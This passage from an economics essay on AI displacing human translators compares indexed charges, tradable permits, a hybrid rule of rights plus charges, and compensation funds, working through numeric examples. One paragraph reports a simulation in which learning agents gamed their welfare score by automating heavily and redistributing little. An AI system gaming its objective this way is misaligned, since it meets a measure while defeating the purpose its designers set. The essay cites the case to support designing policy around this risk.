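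The 0.05, like $\lambda$, has to be based on the joint impact, so it should be the loss per job compared with a market in which no AI service does that job. If it is calculated agent by agent, and rivals can take over any job that a seller skips, the seller's marginal impact is zero. The charge then stays at zero however high $\lambda$ rises, even if the sellers share an account.

An *aggregate-indexed charge* is a price per act that rises with the total loss already measured across all agents in a market. Nobody has to work out how much of the loss each agent caused. A seller with 991 jobs pays for 991, a seller that leaves the market stops paying, and adding ninety empty shell companies doesn't change anyone's bill.

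The charge is also much easier for an AI system to apply, because the system only has to look up a published price instead of simulating the market without itself, as an inaction baseline requires. A company has no reason to add such a penalty to its own system's reward, so in practice a government would have to collect the charge as a tax. An AI system trained to maximise profit after tax would then respond to it without any special design.

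One new problem is that sellers would rush to take the early jobs because they are cheap. A company that did the first 400 jobs would pay an average of about 0.50 each, and the next company would be shut out of the market. Charging the same rate for every job in a year, based on that year's total, would remove most of the reason to rush.

### A cap, or permits that sellers can trade

A cap would stop AI services at 400 jobs. If places went to the first sellers to claim them, one seller might use a place to save a client 1 while another, who could have saved a client 10, was shut out. Tradable permits fix this, because the second seller can buy the first one's permit. With permits, the regulator sets the quantity and trading sets the price, whereas with an indexed charge, the regulator sets a schedule of prices and the sellers determine the quantity.

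When everything goes as expected, the two give the same result. They come apart when the regulator has misjudged the market.

| What happens | Indexed charge ($\kappa=1$) | 400 permits |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 400 jobs, loss of 20 | 400 jobs, loss of 20 |
| Each job earns 2 instead of 1 | 800 jobs, loss of 40 | 400 jobs, loss of 20 |
| Each job costs translators 0.02 instead of 0.05 | 1,000 jobs, loss of 20 | 400 jobs, loss of 8 |

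Permits protect the translators better if AI translation becomes more profitable, which is likely as software gets cheaper. They also suit a market with a tipping point, such as the closure of translation schools, if someone knows roughly where that point is. The charge works better if each job turns out to be less harmful than people feared, since it then lets 600 more jobs go ahead without exceeding the loss everyone had accepted.

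Permits also raise the question of who gets them first. Giving them free to existing AI companies would reward those companies for arriving early. Auctioning them would raise money for the public. If the permits went to translators, they could sell each one for about 1 and receive 400 in total, much as Harvard received an annual payment when a bridge replaced its ferry.

### Fixed limits, with a charge above them

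A charge shouldn't replace rights. If stealing a rival's client list only added to the bill, a rich enough company would pay and steal. A rule that combines the two would work like this:

1. Rights are fixed limits. An AI seller may not steal files, deceive clients or break contracts, however small the total loss is and however much it offers to pay.
2. Up to a set level of loss, competition is free.
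3. Above that level, every AI seller in the market pays the same charge per job, and the charge rises with the joint loss.
4. The charge comes down as the people who lost work recover.

If $L$ is the measured joint loss, $L_0$ the level up to which competition is free, and $m$ the average loss per AI job, the charge is

$$c=\kappa\,m\,\max(L-L_0,\,0)$$

With $\kappa=1$, $m=0.05$ and $L_0=5$, the first 100 jobs are free and the sellers stop after 500, when the translators have lost 25.

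This charge mostly doesn't affect ordinary rivals, partly because it applies to AI sellers and partly because competition within a group doesn't reduce the group's total income. When one human translator wins a job from another, the income stays within the profession. The same is true when a new bakery takes customers from an old one. The total falls when the work leaves the group altogether.

The fourth part of the rule counts only the loss that people still suffer. This brings the charge closer to the best tax in the tax models, which fades over time, whereas a charge on all past losses would never fall. Suppose a tenth of the translators' loss ends each year because some retire and others find work that pays as well. At a loss of 20, the account then drops by 2 a year, which allows 40 more AI jobs. The rule would then slow the change without stopping it permanently.

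It would be unwise to make the loss measure an AI system's goal, though. Kandasamy trained learning agents in a simulated economy to raise his welfare score, and they achieved a good score by automating heavily and redistributing little, which he hadn't designed the score to encourage. He concludes that redistribution needs a separate minimum that gains elsewhere can't offset. This was one small simulation, but the lesson fits the combined rule, under which a seller can't make up for a violated right by keeping the charge low.

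### What buyers give up

Stopping at 400 jobs under the indexed charge means losing 600 jobs worth 1 each to save the translators 30 units of attainable value. This is worthwhile only if one of those units is worth at least 20 jobs. The formula does not establish this, so someone has to decide how much a unit is worth and set $\kappa$ to match.

The economic models suggest a much lower charge. In the example, the charge passes 7% of the fee, the highest rate in Beraja and Zorzi's plan, after 28 jobs. If lawmakers held it at 7%, the sellers would do all 1,000 jobs. The comparison is rough, since the tax in their model falls on investment in machines, not on individual jobs, but it shows that a charge high enough to save a profession is far above what this research supports. Anyone who wants that charge needs another argument, for example that people's options deserve protection even when it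 costs buyers more than it gives sellers. Costinot and Werning conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only imperfect taxes to deal with its effects.

### Numbers that come late and change

An account that officials update once a year would be useless if AI services took all 1,000 jobs in the first year, because the charge would still be zero. Officials could respond faster by counting AI jobs as they happen and multiplying by an older estimate of the loss per job. But that estimate would then affect the charge twice, through the loss so far and through the loss from the next job. In the American payroll data, the employment gap for young workers was 17.9 points before any adjustments and 8.0 after several. A charge based on the larger figure would be about five times as high as one based on the smaller.

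Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even a badly set tax helps, because the damage from over-automation grows with the square of the error, so the first correction removes the most damage. But in their model, a tax more than twice the right rate does more damage than no tax at all. A fivefold disagreement between estimates therefore matters, and starting from the low estimate would be safer.

Better data would help. Even a supporter of regulation, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, called the existing data "fragmented and incomplete" when he endorsed a bill to study AI's effects on jobs (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026). Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to track these effects, including lower pay and fewer hours, which are much closer to devaluation than unemployment is.

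### Who gains protection, and who stays outside

Any charge on AI translation protects people who already translate, as intended, including those whose prices are too high or whose work is bad. It also encourages students to enter a trade with a doubtful future. Phasing the charge out on a published timetable would give those students warning.

The charge could protect established AI companies too, because they would have made their profits while it was low, while a newcomer would pay the full rate from its first day. Exempting small companies would help newcomers but would bring back the problem of assessing each company separately. If each of a thousand companies stayed just below the limit, all would be exempt. Trade law deals with this by also limiting what all the exempt suppliers can sell together, and a charge on AI would need a similar combined limit.

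Sellers outside the scheme are a more serious problem. If four of the ten translation companies operate from a country without the charge and have enough spare capacity, they will take every job that the other six turn down. The translators still lose 50, and the six companies that obey the rule lose business without reducing that loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make a similar point about factories and offices moving abroad, and suggest a border adjustment like those in climate policy. For translation, that would mean charging the publisher that uses the AI service, wherever the service runs. The charge would then cover jobs done by the four foreign companies, but it would be hard to enforce against a publisher that runs a free model on its own computers and sells the result as human work.

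### Paying the losers instead

If the translators' main loss is money, a flat charge of 0.30 per job is a simpler policy. It would let all 1,000 jobs go ahead and raise 300 for the translators. The indexed charge blocks 600 jobs and raises about 200, if each seller pays the charge that applies when they take the job. Beraja and Zorzi agree in principle, since in their model a government that could give displaced workers enough money at the right time would not need to tax automation.

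They doubt that governments will do it. Matching the benefit of their tax would take about $20,000 per displaced worker on average, and the total would far exceed the budget of the American programme for workers who lose jobs to imports. Current proposals are more modest. CBS News reports that Senator Ron Wyden's bill would let people draw unemployment benefits for 52 weeks instead of 26, but only once unemployment reaches 8.5%. Such a bill may not help a freelancer who still has a few jobs.

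A compensation fund also needs a list of victims, which a charge on AI jobs does not. A graduate who never got a first job can't prove that she belongs on that list. Paying everyone in an exposed occupation would be easier, but it would also pay those who are doing well.

Money doesn't restore every option either. A translator who receives her old income for ten years can pay her rent and retrain, which covers most of what she lost, but she can't work in a profession that no longer exists. The money may be enough for someone close to retirement, but time to choose another career may be worth more to a 25-year-old, and slowing the change is the only one of these policies that provides that time.

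The two approaches can share one source of money. A low flat charge from the first job could build a fund while the loss is still small, and the indexed part could start only if losses grew faster than the fund could cover them or people could retrain. Buyers would then keep most of the cheap translations unless the market adjusted poorly.
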